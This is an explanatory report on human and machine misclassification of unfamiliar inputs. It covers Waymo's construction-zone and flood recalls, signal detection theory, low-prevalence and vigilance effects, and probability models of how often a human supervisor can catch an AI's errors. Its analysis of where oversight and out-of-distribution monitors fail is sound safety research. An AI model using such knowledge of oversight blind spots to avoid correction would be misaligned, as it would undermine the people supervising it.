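# How people and AI misclassify the unfamiliar, and what shared errors mean for human supervision

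## Background: novelty, misclassification and human supervision

Misclassification means putting an object or scene in the wrong category. People do it, and so do learned perception systems, the programs that turn camera images and other sensor readings into a description of what is there. Both are more prone to it when they meet a novel stimulus, something unlike what they have learned from. A person often supervises the machine, so it matters how their mistakes relate. There are respectable arguments that a supervisor might catch more of an AI's mistakes if the two err on different cases, and also that the supervisor might catch more if they err alike.

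### Four failures at a closed lane

On May 18, 2026, seven driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes closed for construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reported this in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

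A car's driving software can put it on the wrong side of a row of cones for several reasons. It may fail to detect the cones and plan for an empty lane, which is called a missed detection. It may detect them but mislabel them, for instance as stray equipment rather than a closure. It may label everything correctly but wrongly predict movement, for instance that a work truck will stay put when it is about to reverse. Or it may get all of this right and still choose the wrong action because it gives more weight to another danger, such as a fast car behind.

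Waymo's explanation covers at least two of these. The company wrote that its software had wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognize the construction zone. The first fault is a wrong action, and the second could be a missed detection or a wrong label. Because Waymo wrote "and/or", we can't tell which occurred in any one of the seven cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a clearer case of wrong action. On higher-speed roads, a Waymo vehicle could detect a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross, and slow down without stopping.

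Human drivers fail in the same four ways, and for both people and machines, different failures can look identical on the road. This makes the two harder to compare, because image-recognition experiments test labels almost exclusively, while a passenger or a police officer sees only actions. A person and a machine could agree on the label of every object in a thousand photographs and still act differently at the cones.

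### What novelty means for a model

Most perception systems learn their categories from examples. Engineers collect a large set of images, people label each one from a fixed list (car, cyclist, cone), and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. Nobody defines a cone for the network, so it learns whatever mixture of colour, shape, texture and position happened to separate cones from the other things on the list in those images.

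When a new image arrives, a standard classifier computes a score z for each category and converts the scores into fractions:

p(category k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

The fractions add up to 1 whatever the image shows, and the category with the largest fraction becomes the answer. There is no "none of these" category unless the designers add one.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs that is shown a picture of an airplane. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the airplane scores 4 for cat and 1 for dog. The classifier's formula converts these scores to 95% cat. Scores of −20 and −23 would also give 95%, because only the difference between them counts. The percentage compares cat with dog and does not measure whether the picture resembles either.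 If the airplane has a feature that separated cats from dogs in training, the classifier will give a wrong answer with high confidence.

In machine learning, an input like the airplane is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it differs from the model's training data. Many methods have been developed to flag such inputs so that the system can decline to answer. Li and colleagues argue that many of these methods measure the wrong thing. Some treat an uncertain classification as a sign that the input is OOD. But a classifier can be uncertain whether a blurry photograph shows a cat or a dog even when the photograph clearly belongs to its training distribution, and it can classify the airplane with complete confidence. Other methods measure how far an input lies from the training examples in the network's internal representation, but Li and colleagues object that a large distance there is not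 the same as being OOD either. They found that using larger models, more data and training on sample outliers did not remove the mismatch.

This point concerns classifiers trained only on their own categories, and a vehicle usually has more information than that. A laser range-finder, for example, can detect something solid in the road without identifying it. Still, a car at freeway speed cannot really abstain, because it has to choose between braking, steering and carrying on several times a second.

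Having the training data on record also doesn't settle what counts as new. A data set might include a million cones and many freeways but no lane closed in quite this way. Whether the scene is out-of-distribution (OOD) then depends on whether we compare individual objects or their arrangement.

### What novelty means for a person

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) point out that humans have no finite, controlled training set, only a lifetime of varied experience, so nobody can check whether a given image falls outside it. They propose instead to measure how far an altered image falls outside people's experience by how much the alteration lowers their accuracy compared with ordinary images.

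Their data come from an existing experiment in which people sorted pictures into 16 categories, some of the pictures clean and others blurred, noisy, low in contrast or otherwise degraded. For each kind and level of distortion, Xu and colleagues calculated

Δ = (mean score on distorted images − mean score on clean images) / (standard deviation on clean images)

where the score is the logit of accuracy, ln[a / (1 − a)], a transformation that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. As an illustration, take people who are 95% accurate on clean images and 70% accurate on blurred ones. Their logits are 2.94 and 0.85. If the standard deviation on clean images is 0.5, Δ comes to about −4.2, so the blur has moved them some four standard deviations below their ordinary performance.

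Of the 65 distorted conditions, only 7 left accuracy statistically indistinguishable from the baseline. The conditions fell into four groups, which Xu and colleagues call reference, near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD. People did no better than chance on the extreme-OOD images, which probably contain too little information to reveal much about recognition.

The measure is workable and is the nearest equivalent to OOD that exists for people, but it captures difficulty rather than novelty. A badly blurred car gets a large negative Δ even though everyone has seen a car. Conversely, someone who has never come across a street-sweeping robot may see at once that it is a slow machine and steer around it, losing no accuracy on a novel stimulus. The measure also describes a group of observers, with few people per condition (four in this data), rather than any one person's history.

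### Erring equally often and erring on the same cases

Accuracy measures how many cases a person or machine gets right. An error profile describes which cases they get wrong and which wrong answers they give. In the invented example below, two judges label the same ten road scenes.

| Scene | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Traffic cone | right | right |
| 2. Cyclist | right | right |
| 3. Plastic bag | wrong: "rock" | right |
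| 4. Pedestrian | right | right |
| 5. Flooded lane | wrong: "wet road" | wrong: "wet road" |
| 6. Delivery van | right | right |
| 7. Horse and rider | right | wrong: "cyclist" |
| 8. Overturned trailer | wrong: "wall" | wrong: "parked truck" |
| 9. Stop sign | right | right |
| 10. Motorcycle | right | right |

Each judge is 70% accurate. Suppose A is an AI and B is its supervisor. The supervisor is right about only one of the three scenes the AI gets wrong, the plastic bag. She would have been right about all three if her own errors had fallen on scenes 1, 2 and 4, and about none if they had fallen on scenes 3, 5 and 8. Her accuracy would have been 70% in every case. Two judges' errors are complementary when they fall on different cases, so that each judge could correct the other.

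Some errors will overlap by chance. Two unrelated judges who are each wrong 30% of the time will both be wrong on about 9% of cases, or roughly one scene in ten. The table has two such scenes, which is far too small an excess to mean anything. The error correlation (φ) and the error consistency (κ) both measure overlap while allowing for chance. Both need enough errors to work with, which is one reason researchers use difficult images. Xu and colleagues note that on easy images, two observers can look well aligned because neither makes many mistakes.

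Both judges misclassify scenes 5 and 8, but they give the same wrong answer on the flooded lane and different wrong answers on the trailer. Xu and colleagues use two separate measures here. Error consistency concerns which items two observers miss, and misclassification agreement concerns how often they choose the same wrong label when both are mistaken. If the supervisor can compare answers, the disagreement over the trailer may lead somebody to look again, but there is no disagreement over the flooded lane to prompt a second look. In scene 7, however, the AI is right, and a supervisor who trusts her own eyes will overrule it.

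### Four supervisory roles

The table assumes that the supervisor looks at every case and forms her own opinion. Whether real supervisors do this depends a good deal on the job.

| Role | What the person sees | Time to respond | Is the AI's answer visible first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who watches constantly | The road, and how the car moves | Often a second or two | No, it shows only in what the car does |
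| Test operator | The same, sometimes with a screen of what the software has detected | Much the same | Sometimes, on the screen |
| Remote assistant | Camera images from the vehicle, often with a question | Seconds to minutes | Often, since the question may contain a proposed answer |
| Rater | A finished output, and tools for checking it | Minutes or longer | Depends on how the task is set up |

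The driver and the test operator both sit in the driver's seat, but the operator is employed to catch the failures of unfinished software, while the driver is usually just trying to get somewhere. Neither has time to find out why the software acted as it did, and they have already lost some of their time to respond when a wrong label leads to a wrong movement.

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises a driverless vehicle. If the vehicle's software triggers the requests for help, the assistant sees only the cases in which the software detected some difficulty. A confident error, like labeling the airplane a "cat", would not trigger a request, so the assistant would never see it, even if she could have recognized the airplane herself. Companies can add other triggers so that assistants see more cases. For example, Waymo's remedy for the construction-zone failures included more capacity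 for remote assistance once a vehicle has entered such a zone.

Raters have the most time. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences. Those who worked without help checked about 25 an hour, a little over two minutes each. Other raters had an AI fact-checker, and the researchers varied how much of its work they could see, from search results alone up to its verdict and its confidence in that verdict.

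A supervisor's error profile can depend on what she sees first, which is shown in the last column of the table. If she has already read the AI's verdict, she may rely on it and repeat some of its mistakes. A person and an AI can therefore have quite different error profiles when tested separately but much more similar ones when the person is supervising the AI.

### Two rival intuitions

One intuition is that a supervisor is more useful when her errors differ from the machine's. A supervisor who makes all the same errors as the machine can't catch any of them. If she and a self-driving car both mistake a flooded lane for a wet road, she will let the car go on. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a human and an AI together can beat either one alone when their errors are decorrelated. Their own data partly fit this pattern, since on sentences where the AI was less confident,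 its accuracy dropped further than the human raters' did.

The other intuition is that AI errors similar to human ones are better, because people can anticipate them. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, come close to this view, although they write mainly about language models. They observe that society has built safeguards against common human mistakes, such as rotating casino dealers and writing on a patient's limb before surgery. These safeguards work because human errors follow familiar patterns. Someone who is bad at calculus, for example, tends to be consistently bad at it and will often admit to not knowing. Schneier and Sanders say the mistakes of early 2025 language models were scattered across subjects and came with no sign of ignorance. They suggest research into making models err more like people, and into building new safeguards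 for the errors that models do make.

The same argument applies to a driver supervising an automated car on the freeway. If a row of cones confuses her, she may suspect that the car will misread it too, and take the wheel. She doesn't need to know how to read the cones correctly to do this, only that an error is likely. But if the car's errors are unrelated to hers, she will be alert at the wrong times and relaxed on the clear, dry stretch where the car is about to fail.

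The two intuitions concern different moments. A supervisor can correct an error only if she knows better than the machine once it has gone wrong, whereas to anticipate one she must already be paying attention. Overlap between human and machine errors should make correction harder and anticipation easier, but we can't tell from the arguments alone which effect is larger. The answer may well depend on the supervisor's role, since a rater who examines every output needs foresight much less than a driver who has a second or two to react.

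People may also learn to predict a machine's errors from experience, even when they wouldn't make similar errors themselves. After a hundred trips, a driver might learn that her car mishandles flooded lanes, although she would never misclassify one herself. If people can learn a machine's weaknesses this way, the car's errors would be both different from hers and predictable, which would satisfy both intuitions.

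## Signal detection theory: misses, false alarms and unfamiliar stimuli

A supervisor can miss an obstacle because she had little evidence of it, or because she had some evidence but wanted more before acting. Signal detection theory separates these causes with two numbers, one for how well an observer can tell a signal from noise and one for how much evidence the observer requires before saying yes. It applies to any yes-or-no judgement under uncertainty, so the same two numbers can describe a driver looking for debris and a program doing the same job.

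The theory began in statistics and radar engineering. Tanner and Swets brought it into psychology in *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (1954), to explain how people detect a light against a uniformly lit background. Green and Swets published a book on the theory in 1966.

### Two overlapping bell curves

Suppose each road scene gives an observer a number x, the strength of her evidence that there is an obstacle. This number varies even among empty roads, because shadows and patches of tar can look a bit like debris. Across empty scenes, x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Across scenes with an obstacle, it follows a curve of the same width with a higher mean, d′. The observer says "obstacle" whenever x exceeds a cut-off λ.

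If there is an obstacle, "yes" is a hit and "no" is a miss. If there isn't, "yes" is a false alarm and "no" is a correct rejection. Writing Φ(v) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below v,

hit rate = Φ(d′ − λ)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−λ)

The function z reverses Φ, turning a proportion back into a position on the curve: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. So z(hit rate) equals d′ − λ, and z(false-alarm rate) equals −λ. Subtracting one from the other removes the cut-off:

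d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

This is the sensitivity, the distance between the two curves. Adding them instead, and multiplying by −½, gives the criterion:

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = λ − d′/2

The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the curves to the cut-off. It is zero for a neutral observer and positive for one who is reluctant to say "obstacle". With d′ = 2 and c = 0, the cut-off is one unit above the mean for empty roads and one unit below the mean for obstacles. The observer then detects 84% of obstacles and raises a false alarm on 16% of empty roads.

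### Base rates and costs

Where should the cut-off go? At any value of x, the height of the obstacle curve divided by the height of the empty-road curve is exp[d′(x − d′/2)]. This ratio measures how strongly the evidence favours an obstacle. Saying "yes" is worthwhile once the ratio exceeds the odds against an obstacle, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss. If p is the proportion of scenes with an obstacle, and correct answers cost nothing, taking logarithms gives the best criterion:

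c* = (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)]

If obstacles appear in 1% of scenes and both errors are equally bad, the bracket is 99. Its logarithm is about 4.6, and with d′ = 2 the best criterion is about 2.3 units above the midpoint. The table applies this to 10,000 scenes, of which 100 contain an obstacle.

| Policy | Obstacles missed | False alarms | Total errors | Total cost if a miss costs 99 false alarms |
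|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral criterion, c = 0 | 16 | 1,571 | 1,587 | about 3,100 |
| Strict criterion, c = 2.3 | 90 | 5 | 95 | about 8,900 |
| Never say "obstacle" | 100 | 0 | 100 | 9,900 |

An observer who minimizes her total errors will therefore miss about 90% of obstacles, and she will make only slightly fewer errors than someone who never reports one. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the 99 in the odds is multiplied by 1/99, the logarithm is zero, and the neutral criterion is best again.

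People seem to respond to such incentives. A companion paper, *The human use of information* (Tanner and Swets, 1954), reported two experiments in which observers tended towards the behaviour that maximizes expected gain. Someone with a high miss rate may therefore have adapted to a world where obstacles are rare and false alarms are a nuisance, rather than being careless. Engineers face the same trade-off when they set a car's thresholds, as Uber's engineers did when they suppressed false alarms in their test vehicles.

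### What novelty does to the evidence

A novel stimulus can harm detection in two ways. One is by providing only weak evidence of its presence. Suppose an unfamiliar piece of debris has a mean of 1 rather than 2, so that d′ falls from 2 to 1. If the observer leaves her cut-off at 1, she detects 50% of such objects instead of 84%. Lowering the cut-off to 0 would bring detection back to 84%, but she would then raise a false alarm on half of all empty roads. Someone who cared enough about misses might accept that many false alarms.

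The evidence can also be misleading, so that the observer sees an object as empty space. For example, a pale trailer against a pale sky might produce evidence with a mean of −1, lower than the average for an empty road. With the cut-off at 1, she would detect about 2% of such objects. To detect 84% of them, she would have to move the cut-off to −2, and would then report an obstacle on 98% of empty roads.

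She would also be confident in her mistake. At x = −1, the ratio of the two curves she has learned is exp(−4), or about 0.02. Even if she had initially put the chance of an obstacle at 50%, she would now put it at about 2%. She couldn't detect the mistake from her own evidence. She would need different evidence, such as a range-finder that measures solid surfaces whatever their colour, or experience of objects like this one. A second observer may also help, if the same object doesn't mislead them both.

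### Experiments on rare targets

The theory predicts that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported this in 2005 for people searching images, and psychologists now call it the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) review later experiments in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* and note that making targets rarer, while changing nothing else, can raise miss rates from 10% to 30–40% or more.

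The best evidence on road hazards comes from *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022). Licensed drivers watched dashboard-camera clips, each lasting a third of a second and ending just before the filmed driver visibly reacted. They pressed one key for a hazard and another for none, then saw whether they were correct. In the main experiment, 16 people did this in two sessions on different days, with hazards in half the clips in one session and 4% in the other.

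| | Hazards in 50% of clips | Hazards in 4% of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards missed | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| False alarms | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| Criterion (c) | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.31 | 2.53 |

The difference in d′ was not statistically significant. Participants could see the hazards about as well in both sessions. They demanded more evidence when hazards were rare, but still less than is optimal under signal detection theory. If misses and false alarms count equally, the best criterion for a d′ of 2.53 at 4% prevalence is about 1.26, so participants who cared only about their accuracy score should have missed even more hazards.

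Kosovicheva and colleagues also ruled out some simpler explanations. To check whether people were pressing the "no hazard" key out of habit, they let another group correct their own answers. That group still missed 34.1% of rare hazards, compared with 18.0% of common ones. When the rare hazards were made still rarer, people missed 56.9% of hazards at 1% prevalence and 36.6% at 10%. Warning half of these people about the effect beforehand made no reliable difference. The 1% figure is rough because each person saw only five hazards in that session.

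In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, Song and Wolfe (2024) reanalysed the same responses using danger ratings from 48 other drivers. With feedback after every clip, people missed even the most dangerous quarter of hazards at least twice as often at 4% prevalence as at 50%.

Experts show the same pattern at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough to keep the prevalence of cancer near 1%. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six. The conditions also differed in setting, a clinic versus a laboratory, but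 it seems unlikely that the radiologists tried harder for a study than for what they believed were real patients.

How far this carries over to supervisors depends largely on feedback. When Kosovicheva and colleagues stopped telling people whether each answer was right, the effect nearly vanished. People missed 26.6% of rare hazards, compared with 23.6% of common ones. Song and Wolfe still found a small effect without feedback after adjusting for how dangerous each clip looked. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people used a stricter criterion when targets were rare. The shift averaged 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable change in d′, and was larger when people got feedback after each answer. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the average may be inflated.

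Caruso and colleagues therefore suspect that laboratory studies overstate the problem for jobs without immediate feedback, which would include most checking of AI outputs. Driving is a less clear case, because drivers get some feedback when they brake and find that they didn't need to. The radiologists in the clinic also missed many cancers, even though nobody was telling them as they worked whether their answers were right. The effect on a supervisor is probably real, but the difference between 40% and 18% is not a safe estimate of its size.

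*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation. The researchers had 60 people search for a T among Ls, with the T present in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses. This may not contradict the criterion account, because participants got no feedback, and the criterion shifts least without it. Both explanations could be right under different conditions, but they call for different remedies, because raising the stakes might move a criterion but won't help someone whose mind has wandered.

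### Objects that almost never appear

A particular kind of target can be rare even when targets in general are common, which is closer to the problem of novelty. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) draws on a game in which players screen airport baggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of these appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found them only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Detection rose roughly with the logarithm of an item's frequency, presumably because players had learned to look for what they usually found.

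Attempts to reduce misses of rare targets have had limited success. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and making them answer more slowly. Only bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, but they also increased false alarms.

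Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, instead scattered test cases with known targets through the search and told people how they had done. This reduced misses, but mainly for the kinds of target that appeared in the tests. Eye tracking suggested that the tests had drawn people's attention to those targets' features without changing their criterion. A company could use this method to keep its supervisors alert to cones and flooded lanes, but it would help much less with an object that nobody had thought to include.

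### Watching for a long time

Supervisors of a reliable machine also have to keep watching while nothing happens. In 1948 Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like display for occasional irregular jumps of the hand, and found that they detected fewer as the watch went on. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be attentive had no effect. Feedback can therefore keep a watcher alert, but it can also teach her that there is seldom anything to detect.

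Researchers still disagree about what declines. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, covering 138 experimental conditions, found that sensitivity fell by an average of 0.71 on a standardized scale. But sensitivity is hard to measure in people who make almost no false alarms, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate*. A stricter criterion normally lowers both hits and false alarms. If someone makes no false alarms to begin with, only their hits can fall, and the result looks just like a loss of sensitivity.

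Lapses cause a similar confusion. A watcher who looks away for a minute reports nothing during that minute, whatever her d′ and criterion are when she is looking. Klein and Feltmate describe a large data set that appeared to show a loss of sensitivity, but showed evidence of lapses instead once researchers allowed for them. They conclude that some reported losses of sensitivity are artefacts, but nobody has shown that all are.

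The decline also appears in automated driving. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton had people monitor the road from a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. Detection fell steeply and reactions slowed as the drive went on. Drivers detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019) reports that in a follow-up by the same group, drivers' ability to react to hazards that the automation could not detect dropped by up to 21%. In Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), Greenlee concludes that drivers are not staying alert as they need to.

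We can't tell from these figures whether the drivers saw less, needed more evidence before responding, or stopped looking. The distinction matters less for supervising an automated car than it does in theory, because in all three cases the supervisor is worse at catching the car's errors after 40 minutes than at the start.

### Novelty detection as a task for machines

Unfamiliarity can itself be the signal a machine has to detect. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each input and flags those above a threshold, perhaps so that a self-driving car slows down or calls a remote assistant. A flagged novel input is a hit, and a flagged ordinary one is a false alarm.

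Engineers usually summarize such a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, they move the threshold from strict to lax and plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each setting. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

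AUROC is closely related to d′. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the difference between a novel score and a familiar one has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, so

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

and a d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use this formula for a neighbouring task, which is to tell a model's correct answers from its wrong ones by its confidence. They measured this ability in image networks and language models and found that it varied widely, especially among language models, and did not always go with accuracy. A more accurate model may therefore be worse at signalling its own mistakes. Detecting mistakes is still a different task from detecting novelty, since a model can also get familiar things wrong.

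AUROC does not account for the base rate of novel inputs. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.92, 1% of inputs are novel, and engineers set the threshold to flag only 1% of familiar inputs. Of 10,000 inputs, the detector flags 37 of the 100 novel ones and 99 familiar ones, so most flags are false and most novel inputs are missed. Even an AUROC of 0.99 would give 83 correct flags and 99 false ones. A car that checked ten images a second at that threshold would raise a false flag about every ten seconds, which is far too often for a remote assistant to handle. Combining successive images can help, but only to a limited extent, because a detector that misjudges an object in one frame will probably misjudge it in the next.

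The score also depends on which novel inputs the testers choose, and because it averages over them, it can hide complete failure on some. If a detector ranks 90% of novel inputs above every familiar input and the other 10% below them all, its AUROC is 0.90. But any threshold low enough to catch that 10% would also flag every familiar input.

Detectors that treat low classification confidence as a sign of novelty can fail in this way. The cat-and-dog classifier that assigns a 95% probability of "cat" to an airplane gives misleading evidence, as the pale trailer did, and changing the threshold won't correct it. A high AUROC on a standard set of test images is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will handle objects the car has not yet encountered.

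### Where the theory strains

The simple model has one scale of evidence and two answers, but a driver or a perception system has to choose among many categories. Someone who sees water on a flooded lane and calls it "wet road" has scored a hit if the question was "is anything there?" but a miss if it was "is it dangerous to drive through?". Extending the theory to many categories requires a separate dimension of evidence for each distinction, and d′ and c no longer summarize the result.

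The assumption of equal widths is also doubtful. Obstacles vary more than empty roads do, so their curve may well be wider. If it has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the usual formula gives a d′ of 1.67 with the cut-off at 1 and 2.17 with the cut-off at 2.5, although neither curve has changed. Kosovicheva and colleagues found slightly higher d′ for rare hazards in two of their experiments, and they mention unequal widths as a possible reason. The increase was small compared with the change in criterion, so their main finding still holds.

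The theory is hardest to apply to a signal that nobody has defined in advance, because an experimenter must know what was there to find in order to count hits and misses. People also do worse when their targets are defined more vaguely. In *How did I miss that?*, a laboratory model of how radiologists overlook unexpected findings, 12 people searched for specific objects and for anything belonging to broader categories. When the category targets were rarer than the specific ones, people missed 37.5% of the category targets and 5% of the specific ones.

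Even those participants knew the categories. Kosovicheva and colleagues instead asked people to report anything that would require a response on the road, but the researchers still had to choose the clips and decide which ones contained a hazard. If the researchers and a participant both fail to recognize the same hazard, the clip will be scored as hazard-free, and the participant's miss will count as a correct rejection.

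## Probability models: how many AI mistakes a human can catch

How many of an AI's mistakes a supervisor can correct depends on her error rate, the AI's error rate and how far their errors overlap.

### From error rates to catches

Let e_H be the proportion of cases the human gets wrong and e_A the proportion the AI gets wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on e_H·e_A of the cases. The error correlation, φ, measures the excess over that figure. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two columns of zeros and ones, in which a one marks an error:

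φ = [P(both wrong) − e_H·e_A] / √(e_H(1−e_H)·e_A(1−e_A))

Rearranging this gives the joint error rate:

P(both wrong) = e_H·e_A + φ·√(e_H(1−e_H)·e_A(1−e_A))

The human's error rate on the cases the AI gets wrong is more useful for supervision. It equals P(both wrong) divided by e_A. The table shows this rate for 10,000 cases, with the human and the AI each wrong 10% of the time, so the AI makes 1,000 mistakes.

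| φ | Human wrong, given AI wrong | AI mistakes the human could catch | Correct AI answers the human would dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 900 | 900 |
| 0.4 | 46% | 540 | 540 |
| 0.6 | 64% | 360 | 360 |

The last two columns match because the two error rates are equal. A supervisor who overruled the AI every time they disagreed would therefore introduce as many errors as she corrected, and the final accuracy would be her own 90%. To do better, she needs a way to tell which of them is right, such as a second look or a measure of confidence.

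Disagreement can also help when one kind of error is much worse than the other. Suppose the errors are all missed obstacles, and the car slows down whenever either the driver or the software detects one. It would miss 1% of obstacles at φ = 0 and 6.4% at φ = 0.6, but it would also have some extra false alarms.

φ is harder to interpret when the AI is much more accurate than the person. Take φ = 0.2 and a person who is wrong 10% of the time. If the AI is also wrong 10% of the time, she shares 28% of its mistakes. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, she shares 70% of them. In that second case φ can't go above about 0.30, and at that ceiling she shares every one of the AI's mistakes. So an apparently modest φ can mean that supervision is nearly useless, and if φ stays the same while the AI improves, the supervisor will catch a smaller and smaller share of its errors.

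### Why judges who never communicate fail together

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. One way to make a critical program more reliable is to have separate teams write their own versions and run them side by side. If two versions each failed once in a thousand demands, and failed independently, both would fail on the same demand only once in a million.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, showed why this is too optimistic even if the teams never exchange a word. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x, which is a measure of how difficult x is. Two teams working separately will both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². To get the overall rate, we average θ(x)² over all inputs, and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

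P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance can't be negative, so separate teams fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. Their failures are independent only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If both coins are tossed under the same condition, and the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails on 26% of tosses rather than 25%.

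The effect can be much larger when difficulty varies more. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case in which almost all inputs are easy and the average program fails on one input in 5,000. A majority vote needed 17 programs to get its failure rate below one in a billion, but an engineer who assumed that failures were independent would have thought five were enough.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example that resembles driving because 99% of the demands are trivial and no program ever fails on them. A single program fails on 0.58% of demands. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.0034% of demands, but the true rate is 0.37%, about 110 times higher. When one program fails, the other also fails 64% of the time, because nearly all failures come from the same few difficult demands.

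A second version can still be worth having. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, three-version systems that took a majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some did worse than some single versions.

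A person and an AI come from much more different processes than two teams of programmers do, so they may find different cases difficult. Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to cover this in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). If θ_H is a case's difficulty for people and θ_A its difficulty for AIs of some kind, then

P(both fail) = (mean of θ_H) × (mean of θ_A) + covariance of θ_H and θ_A

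The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both judges, and negative if cases hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the example below, each judge is wrong on 2% of one half of the cases and 30% of the other half, or 16% overall.

| Hard cases | Both wrong | Human wrong, given AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same half for both | 4.52% | 28% |
| Unrelated | 2.56% | 16% |
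| Opposite halves | 0.6% | 4% |

Development can also change how much the errors overlap. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. Something similar could happen with a supervised AI. If engineers mostly correct the mistakes supervisors notice, a growing share of the remaining mistakes will be ones supervisors miss.

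In these models, φ can also be high when the human and the AI share no misconception. Suppose a fifth of all cases are so unclear that the human and the AI each get 48% of them wrong, but only 0.5% of the rest. Each then has an overall error rate of 10%, and φ is 0.4, even though their answers on any given case are unrelated. Clearer images would reduce this kind of overlap, but they wouldn't help if both had learned to mistake the same clearly visible object for something else.

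### Easy cases, hard cases and referral

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies this reasoning to people who read mammograms with a computer aid. The aid marks features that might be cancer, and the reader decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. If readers searched each film before checking the aid's marks, a cancer would go undetected only if both the reader and the aid missed it, and the covariance formula would apply directly.

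Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers keep the two steps separate, because seeing the marks may influence how they judge the rest of the film. They therefore used two miss rates for the reader, one for cancers the aid has marked and one for cancers it has not. Their numbers are illustrative, but they consider the orders of magnitude realistic.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
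| Aid fails to mark the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses a marked cancer | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses an unmarked cancer | 18% | 90% |
| Reader misses the cancer, overall | 14.3% | 60.5% |

The same reader with the same aid would miss 23.5% of cancers in a trial where a fifth of them were difficult, and 18.9% in a clinic where a tenth were. We can therefore learn little about a supervisor from her error rate unless we know which cases she was given.

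In this example, improving the aid would help more with difficult cancers than with easy ones. Making it fail a tenth as often on easy cancers would lower the clinic's miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, because readers find most of those cancers without a mark. The same improvement on difficult cancers would lower the rate to 17.1%. Even an aid that marked every cancer would leave it at 16.6% unless readers also got better at interpreting what the aid marked.

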